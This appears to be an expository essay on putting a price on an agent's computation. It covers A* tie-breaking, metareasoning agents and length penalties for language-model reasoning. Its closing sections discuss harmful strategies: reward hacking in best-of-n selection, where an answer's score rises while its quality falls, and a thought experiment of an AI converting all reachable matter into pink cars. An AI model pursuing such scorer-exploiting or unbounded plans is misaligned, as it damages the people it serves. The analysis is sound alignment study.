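States whose estimated total cost equals the cost of the best plan can make up most of a search. *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) examined 1,104 problems from the International Planning Competition. In many of them, almost all the states that A* might need to expand were tied at the optimal cost. With five minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem, and the same method of estimating costs, A* solved 443 problems when it expanded the oldest tied state first and 558 when it expanded the newest first. It solved 565 when it first expanded the tied state with the lowest estimated remaining cost and broke any remaining ties by taking the newest.

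Zero-cost actions can make these ties much more common. If a planner minimises fuel and loading a truck uses none, many different loading sequences have the same total. Asai and Fukunaga found large differences between tie-breaking rules on such problems, even when the rules took the estimated remaining cost into account.

No standard tie-breaking rule works best everywhere. *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (Fukunaga, 2026) compares nine common rules and proves that for any two of them, each can beat the other by an arbitrarily large number of expansions. In one example, two rules both prefer states with the lowest estimated remaining cost, but one then takes the oldest state and the other the newest. On a small grid with a corridor to the goal and another opening to a dead end, the oldest-first rule enters the corridor and expands 10 states,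 while the newest-first rule explores the dead end first and expands 27. Transposing the grid reverses the result.

The cells in the dead end have the same estimated total as those in the corridor, but no useful plan passes through the dead end. A tie in the estimates does not show that the plans are equivalent. Removing the influence of ties does not necessarily save any search either. Fukunaga shows that, under mild conditions, giving the estimated remaining cost slightly less weight makes A* expand the same states under every tie-breaking rule, because it then has to expand all the states that were previously tied. In one six-state example, A* expands 2, 3 or 4 states at full weight, depending on which of three rules it uses, and 4 under every rule when the weight is slightly lower.

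Actions with very low costs can delay the discovery of a plan as well as its proof. Cushing and colleagues use a counter that wraps round at the ends of its range. A ten-bit version runs from 0 to 1,023, and a program has to move it from 0 to 1,022. Adding or subtracting 1 costs 1, except that wrapping round costs 512. The program can add 1 a total of 1,022 times, at a cost of 1,022, or subtract 1 twice, at a cost of 513. If it searches in order of cost with no estimate to guide it, it counts up through about 500 values before it explores beyond the first subtraction, which costs 512. If it searches in order of the number of actions, it finds the two-action plan almost immediately. With a 1,000-bit counter, the search in order of cost would never finish in practice.

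Searching in order of cost is twice as fast for targets in the lower half of the counter's range, but it can be much slower when action costs differ widely. If the lowest action cost is a fraction ε of the highest, the time to find a plan with d actions can grow as b^(d/ε). With ε = 0.1, finding a ten-action plan could take as long as searching through all sequences of 100 actions.

Standard A* returns no plan until it has proved that the plan is the cheapest, so if a computation penalty makes the agent stop before then, it has only its default plan. Cushing and colleagues describe a search that reports each plan it finds and then keeps looking for cheaper ones. An agent that uses this search can keep the ten-action plan without proving that it is the cheapest.

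### What a price changes

If the household robot knows that all orders of its errands are equivalent, it should stop searching once it finds one, given any positive computation penalty. A penalty of a millionth of a point works as well as a penalty of 1 point.

Suppose instead that the agent has evaluated one order and does not know whether the others are equivalent. It assigns a 50% probability to order mattering. It believes that if order matters, each other order has an independent 10% chance of being worth 10 points more than the evaluated one, and none is worth more than that. In fact, all the orders are equivalent.

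Each disappointing result makes the robot more confident that order does not matter. After n disappointing results, the probability that order matters is 0.9ⁿ/(1 + 0.9ⁿ). If order matters, trying the next order would gain an average of 10 × 0.1 = 1 point, so this probability is also the expected gain in points. The robot should stop once the expected gain falls below c, because the expected gain never rises again.

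| Price c | Further orders evaluated | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 0.001 | 66 | 0.066 |
| 0 | All 3,628,799 | 0 |

Even the smallest penalty in the table prevents almost all of the pointless search. Each tenfold cut in the penalty adds only about 22 evaluations, a much weaker effect than in the ticket machine, where search length grows with the square root of the cut. But the robot does not learn from the penalty that the orders are equivalent. At a penalty of 0.01, it stops while it still assigns a probability of about 1% to order mattering.

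The robot could instead settle the question by checking all 45 pairs of the ten errands. If it can establish that swapping the errands in any pair, when they are next to each other, never changes the result or the cost, then all 3,628,800 orders are equivalent, because a series of such swaps can turn any order into any other. At a penalty of 0.01 per pair, this proof would incur a total penalty of 0.45.

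Cserna, Ruml and Frank (2017), in *Planning Time to Think*, tested Slo'RTS, an algorithm that decides whether more planning is worth the delay. It plans while the agent is moving and can choose a slower action to gain planning time. It chose the fast action when there was little uncertainty about the values of two later options, or when both values were very uncertain but so similar that the choice hardly mattered. It chose the slower action when one option had a fairly certain value and the other might turn out to be much better. These were simple synthetic tests, and the algorithm's decisions depend on how accurate its estimates of the options are.

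### Reducing repeated search without a price

Merging duplicate states removes much of the repetition in the errands problem, but the number of states still doubles with each additional errand. Twenty errands have 1,048,576 possible sets of finished errands, and thirty have more than a billion. Each state also has to include everything relevant, such as the robot's location if travel time between errands matters. Ten errands at ten different places then have 5,121 states.

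When two partial plans reach the same state, A* keeps only the one with the lower g-value. Cserna and colleagues point out that this can be a mistake if the agent plans while it acts. A driver who slows down before a motorway exit reaches it later but has more time to study the map. The slower approach may lead to a better choice of exit, even though a conventional planner would discard it.

Exploiting symmetry can remove far more search. If a robot has ten identical letters to post at the same postbox, it needs to track only how many it has posted, which leaves 11 states instead of 1,024. Helmert and Röger note that when the balls in Gripper are treated as interchangeable, the time needed to solve a problem grows only as a low power of the number of balls. But the program must recognise the symmetry, and Helmert and Röger reported in 2008 that clean, general ways of exploiting it were still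 rare. The symmetry must also be exact. If one letter is slightly more urgent than the others, the program can no longer treat all ten as interchangeable.

A program can also fix the order of actions that do not affect each other. The household robot could consider its errands only in alphabetical order, leaving a single sequence. Helmert and Röger describe related methods, called partial-order reduction, as powerful in searches that do not merge duplicates but difficult to combine with algorithms that do, such as A*.

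None of these methods deals with plans that are almost equally good. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) describes robots that keep replacing a workable route with one that is less than 1% better, and calls this optimality compulsion. In a related failure, two routes are so nearly equal that rounding errors or small map updates keep changing which one looks better, and the robot repeatedly changes its choice of first step.

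Howard's remedy is a minimum improvement. The robot switches to a new route only if

cost of new route + cost of switching ≤ cost of current route − Δ

where Δ is the smallest saving that counts, for example 1–2% of the cost of the whole task. If the current route costs 100, switching costs 0.5 and Δ is 2, a new route must cost 97.5 or less. After switching, the robot follows the new route for a few steps before it reconsiders, unless the route becomes unsafe, a much better one appears, or it observes something that changes the comparison. Howard illustrates these failures with small grid worlds.

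The rule can reject real improvements. In this example, the robot may stay on a route that costs almost 2.5 more than the best alternative it has found. If the planner tries to improve its current route through small edits that each save 1%, it will reject the first and never reach the tenth, even if the ten together would have saved nearly 10%.

Requiring a minimum improvement limits how often the robot changes its plan but not how much it computes. The switching penalty applies only when the robot accepts a new route, so a robot that generates a thousand routes and rejects them all incurs no penalty. Howard also suggests restricting how often the planner runs. A computation penalty directly discourages excess computation because it applies to every route the robot examines, including those it rejects.

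## Useful search lost when the price is too high

A computation penalty can stop a planning agent from doing search that would have been worth the penalty. Suppose an agent has an acceptable plan, and five more steps of search would find one worth 0.3 more, though the first four steps improve nothing by themselves. At a penalty of 0.02 per step, the five steps incur a total penalty of 0.1 and bring a net gain of 0.2. But an agent that looks only one step ahead expects a penalty of 0.02 and no improvement, so it stops.

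Lowering the price doesn't help this agent, because any positive price exceeds its expected gain of zero. An agent that evaluates the five steps together would go ahead at any price below 0.06 per step. Above 0.06, even an agent that plans its search perfectly should stop. At a price of 0.07, stopping is the right decision if each step really uses 0.07 worth of electricity and time. But if a step really uses only 0.01, and the designer set the price at 0.07 to discourage long searches, stopping loses 0.25, which is the improvement of 0.3 minus the 0.05 worth of electricity and time that the five steps would use.

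Usually the agent can't be sure that the better plan exists. If it finds out only at the fifth step, the search is worthwhile when the chance of success is above one in three. If the first step reveals whether the search will fail, the agent risks only 0.02 to find out, and a chance above one in eleven is enough. A high computation penalty therefore most discourages searches that give no early sign of success.

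One remedy is to treat a group of steps as a single computation, so that the agent compares 0.3 with 0.1. The agent then needs a way to choose which groups to consider. It could also learn from experience that a first step with no immediate benefit often leads to a large gain four steps later. But it can learn this only if it completes some of these searches during training, and a high penalty makes that less likely.

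### Lookup tables and new situations

A broader objection is that penalising computation makes an agent less general. The fastest way to choose an action is to look it up in a table of the situations the agent usually meets. A binary tree, which halves the remaining possibilities with each comparison, can find one of 1,024 known situations in ten comparisons, but it has no answer for a situation outside the table. An agent could instead simulate the process that produces the situations, which would work almost anywhere but could take an enormous amount of computation. If agents have to trade generality for speed, a computation penalty pushes them towards using the table.

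In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for a successful delivery and 0 for a failed one. It can look up a route to any of 1,024 regular addresses in 10 steps, or use a map to plan a route to any address in 1,000 steps. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the total penalty is 0.01 for a lookup and 1 for planning.

| Share of deliveries to new addresses | Table only | Planning only | Table first, planning if the address is missing |
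|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.99 | 9 | 9.99 |
| 5% | 9.49 | 9 | 9.94 |
| 20% | 7.99 | 9 | 9.79 |

The table alone works better than planning alone when fewer than about one delivery in ten goes to a new address. Combining them is better still, because the robot plans only when it has to. With this penalty, the robot plans less often, but it can still plan. If the penalty rises above 0.01 per step, the total penalty for planning a route is more than the delivery is worth, and the robot should give up on new addresses.

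The objection is stronger when the penalty is part of training. If the robot never meets a new address in training, the table scores 9.99 with or without the planner. Training then provides no reason to keep the planner, and its absence becomes noticeable only when the robot moves to another town. A literal table soon becomes impractical, since covering every combination of thirty yes-or-no features would take more than a billion entries. In practice, the penalty is more likely to favour quick rules of thumb that work on the training examples.

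### Agents trained with a price on computation

In 2016, Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time, a method that lets a neural network adjust how many internal steps it takes on each input. Training minimizes the network's error plus a penalty that grows with the number of steps, so the network learns to take extra steps where they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty.

Wang's *Dynamic Thinker* gives an earlier agent, Thinker, the option to stop searching and act. Thinker explores a tree of possible futures, uses a neural network to choose which branch to follow next, and acts after a fixed number of search steps. Wang trained Dynamic Thinker by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and subtracted a constant penalty from the reward for every search step.

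In the test task, the agent fills a knapsack with a 20-pound limit, choosing one item at a time from nine with different weights and values. The best selection earns 1. Two other versions of the task add a bonus of 1 or 2 for finding the best selection, so one mistake can lose most of the reward. Wang compared Dynamic Thinker with six versions of Thinker that take between 3 and 19 steps per action. The table shows average returns after subtracting the penalty, with the number of steps per action in brackets. "Fixed" is whichever version of Thinker did best at that penalty.

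| Price per step | No bonus: Dynamic | No bonus: Fixed | Bonus of 1: Dynamic | Bonus of 1: Fixed | Bonus of 2: Dynamic | Bonus of 2: Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.938 (7.2) | 1.933 (13) | 2.672 (19.8) | 2.767 (19) |
| 0.0001 | 0.981 (7.9) | 0.962 (19) | – | – | 2.718 (17.1) | 2.760 (19) |
| 0.00025 | 0.971 (5.7) | 0.956 (9) | 1.936 (7.4) | 1.921 (13) | 2.717 (19.5) | 2.749 (19) |
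| 0.0005 | 0.960 (4.5) | 0.948 (9) | 1.930 (7.1) | 1.909 (13) | 2.789 (9.8) | 2.731 (19) |
| 0.001 | 0.954 (3.4) | 0.932 (9) | 1.921 (7.2) | 1.886 (13) | 2.731 (14.0) | 2.696 (19) |
| 0.0015 | 0.944 (3.2) | 0.916 (9) | 1.909 (6.9) | 1.862 (13) | 2.768 (8.7) | 2.669 (13) |
| 0.002 | 0.933 (3.0) | 0.900 (9) | 1.899 (6.9) | 1.839 (13) | 2.710 (8.8) | 2.643 (13) |
| 0.004 | – | – | 1.767 (7.3) | 1.745 (13) | 2.611 (7.9) | 2.538 (13) |
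| 0.008 | – | – | 1.212 (3.8) | 1.600 (9) | 2.108 (7.3) | 2.389 (9) |

Without a bonus, Dynamic Thinker beats every version with a fixed number of search steps at every penalty tested, and it searches less as the penalty rises. With a bonus, it does badly at the highest penalty. When the bonus is 1 and the penalty is 0.008, it takes 3.8 steps per action and earns 1.212, while a version that always takes nine steps earns 1.600. More search would have gained more than it lost in penalties, but the agent failed to learn this. The five-step example suggests a possible reason. Early in training, the agent rarely finds the best selection, so searching brings penalties and few bonuses, and the agent may learn to stop searching before it learns to search well.

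Dynamic Thinker also falls behind when the bonus is 2 and the penalty is very low. With no penalty, it takes 19.8 steps and earns 2.672. With a penalty of 0.0005, it takes 9.8 steps and earns 2.789 even after subtracting the penalty, so a small penalty improves its choices and shortens its search. More search should not make a perfectly trained agent choose worse, so this result probably reflects the difficulty of learning to use long searches.

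The agent also learned when to search. With a bonus of 2 and a computation penalty of 0.0015, it often took the maximum of 20 search steps before its first choice, when one wrong item can rule out the bonus. Without a bonus, and with a penalty of 0.0005, it did not search before its first choice but searched more as the episode went on. Wang suggests that the problem becomes easier to search when fewer items remain. The task has only 512 possible sets of items.

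A price can also apply to how often an agent makes decisions. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solar panel that turns to follow the sun. Its controller runs on energy that the panel could otherwise have exported, so the energy used for each decision is a natural price.

Orenstein and colleagues ran their experiments on Atari video games, which have no natural price for computation. They set the price of a decision in each game equal to the average reward per time step that a standard agent, DQN, earned in that game. DQN makes 12 decisions per second. Their modified version, Compute DQN, chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, and can make as few as 1.5 decisions per second. The price applies to each decision but not to repeating an action. They trained both agents for 40 million decisions per game and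 averaged the results over ten runs.

Compute DQN scored higher than DQN on 75% of the 46 games and made 3.6 decisions per second on average, a little under a third of DQN's rate. Its largest gain was 487%, on Amidar, and its largest loss was 30%, on Demon Attack. The computation penalty may not explain the higher scores. Orenstein and colleagues point out that repeating actions can help an agent explore and learn which actions led to a reward. Compute DQN also played more of each game in training, because the same number of decisions covered more frames.

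In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, Compute DQN halved its rate of decisions within the first million decisions of training, because it could not yet play well enough for frequent decisions to be worth the penalty. Its rate rose again as its play improved, so the initial drop didn't stop it from learning. Once trained, it made more decisions when the ball sped up or the paddle shrank, and fewer when the ball was trapped behind the bricks. The experiment shows that an agent can learn when a decision is worth the penalty, but it involves no search through plans, since each decision runs the same neural network once.

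### Length penalties in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token takes computation, so developers can discourage long reasoning with a length penalty, in which every token written reduces the training reward.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, took their reward from the value of computation:

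log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × L

Here P is the probability the model gives the correct answer, L is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and γ is the penalty per token. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises this probability. For each question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning, and De Sabbata and colleagues trained it on those that scored above average.

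On questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, Llama-3.2-3B wrote 171 tokens with this method and 223 with STaR, a similar method without a computation penalty. Its accuracy was 50.1% with this method and 47.4% with STaR. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 146 tokens instead of 215, and its accuracy was 63.5% instead of 61.9%. The margins of error overlap, so the results show that accuracy was maintained but not that it improved. The models also wrote less on questions they could already answer without reasoning.

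Newer reasoning models can write more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem. For these, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the usual reward as:

- 1 − γ × L for a correct answer
- 0 for a wrong answer

*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another common version, in which the penalty also applies to wrong answers.

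Whether a length penalty removes useful search depends on how much of the reasoning was useful. In *SmartThinker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used another language model to classify the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 50 mathematics problems. It classified 86.9% of the reasoning as exploring alternatives, 6.1% as pivotal reasoning, 2.7% as verification and explanation, and 1.1% as repetition and rephrasing. After training with a length penalty, exploration fell to 77.3% and pivotal reasoning rose to 16.0%, while repetition fell to 0.7% and verification barely changed. By this count, literal repetition and checking contribute little to overlong reasoning. The classification doesn't show how many of the alternatives were new ways of reaching a solution the model already had.

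Jiang and colleagues measured redundancy in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by cutting off the end and making the model answer from what was left. They divided the reasoning at points where the model was very uncertain about its next token, often at words such as "wait" or "maybe". On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four saved 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6%. The model therefore usually had its answer well before it stopped, but much of its earlier reasoning was useful.

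*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each section of reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer. Most sections added little or nothing, and only 4% had a gain above 0.5. This measure can overstate how much of the reasoning is useless, because a section with no immediate gain may still prepare for a later gain, as in the five-step example.

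### One penalty for easy and hard problems

A fixed penalty per token discourages reasoning much more on hard problems, because they need more tokens. Suppose the penalty γ is 0.00005 per token and a model solves a hard problem half the time with 12,000 tokens of reasoning. A correct answer earns 0.4, so the average reward is 0.2. If the model halves its reasoning and solves the problem only 30% of the time, a correct answer earns 0.7 and the average reward is 0.21. Training would favour the shorter reasoning even though accuracy falls by 20 percentage points. On an easy problem that the model always solves with 400 tokens, halving the reasoning raises the reward for a correct answer only from 0.98 to 0.99, so training would favour the shorter reasoning only if accuracy fell by less than about 1 percentage point.

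The training method can make this worse. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of these studies use, the model writes several answers to each question. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and take 4,000 tokens, one is correct and takes 16,000, and one is wrong. At the same γ, the average score is 0.625 and the long correct answer scores 0.2, so training makes both it and the wrong answer less likely. Hu and colleagues identify this as a reason fixed length penalties suppress reasoning on complex questions.

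Peng and colleagues describe a related problem when few answers are correct. If only two of eight answers are correct and both take 10,000 tokens, each scores 0.75 above the group's average without the penalty but only 0.375 above it with the penalty, even though neither is long for a correct answer. GRPO also divides these differences by the spread of scores in the group, which would cancel the effect in this example, so the practical damage is less clear.

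Peng and colleagues tested a uniform penalty on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using four sets of mathematics problems that range from primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AMC23 and AIME25). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 (1,683) | 85.0 (4,662) | 71.8 (7,945) | 21.9 (12,158) | 65.0 (6,612) |
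| No length penalty | 85.1 (1,921) | 86.1 (4,166) | 76.1 (6,953) | 25.0 (11,202) | 68.1 (6,061) |
| Uniform penalty | 76.1 (421) | 84.3 (3,069) | 74.5 (5,336) | 23.3 (10,160) | 64.6 (4,747) |
| Penalty scaled by difficulty | 85.0 (1,211) | 86.2 (3,248) | 76.3 (5,556) | 26.5 (9,616) | 68.5 (4,908) |

The uniform penalty lowered accuracy on all four sets compared with training without a length penalty. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on AIME25, or about half a problem in a set of 30. The largest loss, 9 points, was on the easiest set, GSM8K, where the model cut its reasoning by 78%. This doesn't fit the explanation that a uniform penalty mainly hurts hard problems. All of the training problems came from competitions, so the model may have learned to shorten its reasoning on those and then done the same on easier questions it wasn't trained on.

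Jiang and colleagues report a similar pattern for Efficient Reason, an earlier method with a uniform penalty. The method lowered the same model's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.1% to 78.1%, while accuracy on AIME24, another competition set, rose from 27.9% to 29.2%.

Li and colleagues found a clearer loss of accuracy on hard problems. When they gave every section of reasoning the same penalty, accuracy on AIME24 was 25.2%, compared with 32.5% when they trained without a penalty. A uniform penalty can therefore reduce accuracy on both easy and hard problems, depending on its form and on the training questions.

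### Scaling the penalty to the problem

Peng and colleagues multiply the length penalty for each question by the proportion of the model's answers that are correct. If seven of eight are correct, almost the full penalty applies, but if only one is, the penalty falls to an eighth of its full size. They also compare each correct answer's length only with those of other correct answers. In the table above, the model trained this way uses 19% fewer tokens than the one trained without a penalty and has slightly higher average accuracy.

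The scaling matters most on AIME25, the hardest set. Removing it alone lowered accuracy there from 26.5% to 21.9%, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed about the same. In a separate test, strengthening the scaled penalty lowered accuracy on AIME25 from 24.9% to 23.1%, whereas a moderate increase helped on MATH500.

Hu and colleagues instead estimate the best length for each question. They assume that the lengths of all the model's answers follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and that the lengths of its correct answers follow another with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If σ₁ is larger than σ₂, an answer is most likely to be correct at a length of

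(σ₁²μ₂ − σ₂²μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

If the answers average 8,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and the correct ones average 7,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000, the estimated best length is 6,200 tokens. If the correct answers average 9,000 instead, the estimate rises to 9,800. Training penalises only correct answers longer than the estimate, and limits the penalty so that no correct answer scores below the group's average. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that modelling answer lengths as bell curves is a strong simplification.

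Because of this limit, Hu and colleagues' penalty is zero when a question is easy enough that all the answers are correct, whereas Peng and colleagues' penalty is then at its highest. Hu and colleagues' model can still learn to answer easy questions briefly by training on questions it sometimes gets wrong.

They tested the method on MATH500, AMC23 and AIME25.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
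|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.7% | 61.9% | 9,980 | 5,169 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.1% | 74.5% | 8,463 | 5,382 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 13,040 | 7,747 |

When Hu and colleagues gave the length penalty a fixed weight, the 1.5B model averaged only 3,644 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 57.5%, below its starting level.

### Penalising some steps more than others

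Even on a single problem, some parts of the reasoning are more useful than others. Li and colleagues divide each answer's reasoning into sections of about 350 tokens and measure how much each section raises the log-probability of the correct answer. If the answer is longer than the median correct answer to the same question, they calculate a total penalty:

P = λ × (L − T) / T

L is the answer's length, T is the median length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, a 6,000-token answer to a question with a median of 4,000 tokens has a total penalty of 0.5. Each section receives a share of this penalty in proportion to exp(−g/τ), where g is the section's gain and τ controls how sharply the shares differ. A section with a gain equal to τ receives about 37% as much penalty as one with no gain. The section rewards affect training only when the final answer is correct.

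Li and colleagues compared several versions on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The averages also include MATH-500 and AMC23.

| Version | AIME24 | AIME25 | OlympiadBench | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | 23.5% | 35.1% | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| No length penalty | 32.5% | 24.3% | 42.7% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Same penalty for every section | 25.2% | 20.6% | 43.0% | 49.1% | 2,250 |
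| Penalty for excess length, spread evenly | 32.9% | 25.4% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Penalty for excess length, mostly on less useful sections | 33.9% | 23.3% | 45.1% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Directing the penalty at less useful sections saved 1,190 more tokens than spreading it evenly, with the same average accuracy. But on AIME25, the selective version scored 2.1 points lower than the even one and did no better than the original model. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the full method raised average accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8% and cut the average length from 8,283 tokens to 4,072.

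Jiang and colleagues target individual tokens. They take the shortest correct answer in each group as a reference and leave rewards unchanged up to that length. Beyond it, they penalise only tokens where the model's prediction was very uncertain, because these often start another round of checking. On four mathematics sets, the 1.5B model's average accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%, and its answers shrank from 6,467 tokens to 3,048. Efficient Reason reached almost the same length, 3,123 tokens, but its accuracy was only 62.9%. When Jiang and colleagues penalised an equal number of randomly chosen tokens on the 7B model, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 88.5%, compared with 91.7% for the targeted version. The amount of reasoning a penalty removes is therefore a poor guide to its effect on accuracy.

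### When shorter reasoning raises accuracy

Extra reasoning can make an answer worse if the model finds the correct solution and then abandons it. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) examines this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's wrong answers on MATH-500. At full precision, the model had reached the correct solution at some point in 19 of its 72 errors. After one kind of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, it had done so in 139 of 265.

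Lotfi and colleagues then made the models less likely to choose 50 tokens that often signal hesitation, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". This penalty applies while the model writes and requires no further training. Across five models of up to 32 billion parameters, it shortened reasoning by 12–23% on average and generally maintained or improved accuracy. A similar penalty on mathematical and formatting tokens lengthened reasoning by up to 41% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5%.

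In the training studies, it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from shorter reasoning. Peng and colleagues' 1.5B model improved from 65.0% to 68.1% when trained without a length penalty, and to 68.5% with the scaled penalty. Li and colleagues' model improved from 47.7% to 52.5% without a penalty and to 53.4% with one. In both cases, training on mathematics problems without a length penalty produced most of the gain. Hu and colleagues report a larger improvement on AIME25, from 35.0% to 40.8% for the 7B model, but they compare the trained model with the model before training, so their result doesn't separate the effect of shorter reasoning from the effect of training.

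### Shorter reasoning on new subjects

Hu and colleagues took two of their models that had been trained to be brief on mathematics and tested them on general knowledge, programming and a further set of mathematics questions. The 1.5B model's average accuracy rose from 55.8% to 56.5%, and its reasoning shortened by 36%. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.4%, with reasoning 27% shorter. This suggests that the length penalties did not make the models rely on narrow shortcuts, which should have made them worse on other subjects.

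Jiang and colleagues tested their models on questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their 7B model improved from 41.1% to 43.9% on the LSAT and from 48.9% to 51.3% on GPQA, while using about half as many tokens. The 1.5B model's improvement on the LSAT, from 22.8% to 25.9%, is less informative because guessing among the five options would score about 20%. Efficient Reason's uniform penalty changed accuracy on these two tests by no more than 1.1 points for either model.

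These results are evidence against a general loss of ability, but the test subjects were missing only from the length training. Earlier training had probably included plenty of law, science and programming text, so the tests are more like sending the robot to an address already in its table than moving it to another town.

One other method in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, VeriThinker, did lose accuracy on a new subject, and testing it only on mathematics would not have revealed the loss. VeriThinker shortens reasoning by training a model to check solutions. The 7B model's average accuracy on the four main mathematics sets barely changed, from 74.1% to 73.5%, but its accuracy on the LSAT fell from 41.1% to 29.5%.

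## Harmful strategies that a weak penalty lets through

Weakening the computation penalty lets an agent find better plans, but it also gives the agent more chances to find a plan whose apparent score, the value the agent's own measure assigns it, is far too high. A harmful strategy is a plan with a high apparent score that does serious damage by the standards of the people the agent serves. An agent that finds one will prefer it to any harmless plan with a lower apparent score. A computation penalty can prevent this only if the agent stops searching before it finds the harmful strategy.

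### Choosing the highest score selects for errors

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average but gets zero.

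The gap widens with more options, with the highest estimate averaging 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A comment under *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* points out that mild optimisation, which pursues a goal without pressing for the best possible result, reduces this bias but does not remove it. Cutting the search from 1,000 options to ten still leaves an average overestimate of 1.54.

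An overestimate does no damage by itself. In this example every option is worth the same, so the search neither helps nor harms the decision-maker. If the plans differ in quality, more search can help despite the errors. Suppose quality and error are independent and both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring plan then has an average apparent score of 3.55 in a search of 100 plans and 4.58 in a search of 1,000. In both cases, on average, half of the score is quality and half is error. The longer search therefore raises true quality from 1.77 to 2.29, and raises the overestimate by the same amount.

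An agent that knew these facts could halve every score and expect the right result. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, objects that this correction relies on the agent's assumptions about its own errors. If those assumptions are badly wrong for some plans, a wide enough search will tend to find those plans.

### When longer search makes the result worse

Researchers have studied this problem in language models through best-of-n selection. A model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Raising n lengthens the search. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways in which true quality can change as n rises:

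- It keeps improving.
- It improves and then declines.
- It declines and then improves.
- It declines from the start.

When quality improves and then declines, Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the score of the chosen answer keeps rising while its true quality falls.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, trace these patterns to the relation between score and quality among the very highest scores. They rank all the answers the model might give from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), and write Q(u) for the average true quality of answers at rank u. The average quality of the answer chosen from N candidates is then

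V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. The factor N × u^(N−1) is the weight on each rank, and as N grows it moves towards the top. With 64 candidates, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of ranks about half the time. A fault that affects only those ranks would hardly show in the score's average accuracy, but it could decide what the system returns.

The outcome of a very long search depends on how the errors behave. The first three rows below assume that true quality has upper and lower limits and that the errors are independent of it.

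| Errors in the score | True quality as the search grows |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed | Keeps improving towards the best possible |
| Laplace distribution, where large errors are more common | Improves, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, where even enormous errors are not negligibly rare | Returns to the average of a randomly chosen answer |
| Normally distributed, but largest for bad answers | Can end below that average |

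When errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is much more likely to come from an extreme error than from high quality, so it is almost no evidence of quality. A score that tracks quality more closely delays the decline but does not prevent it. In the last row, most of the extreme scores come from bad answers, because their errors vary most. This case is the closest to a harmful strategy, which is a bad plan that scores high because of a large error.

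Gui and colleagues found few such failures. In public sets of 32 answers per question, covering several subjects and scoring models, they found failures only in code generation. They found another in a separate mathematics experiment, where a scoring model saw only the answers. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and was about 6 percentage points lower at 256. When the scoring model saw the questions too, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and showed no statistically clear decline. The failure also disappeared when they kept the usual format but masked the question, so the unusual format may have caused it. These failures were wrong answers, which are much less serious than the damage a planning agent might do.

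### Painting one car pink

Giving an agent a limited goal does not necessarily limit how hard it searches. Arbital's *Mild optimization* considers an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car has become pink and 0 otherwise. Painting more cars brings no further utility, but the AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has a higher expected utility than a plan with a 0.999 chance, so the AI should keep looking for improvements. If turning all the matter it can reach into pink cars makes success very slightly more likely, it should choose that plan.

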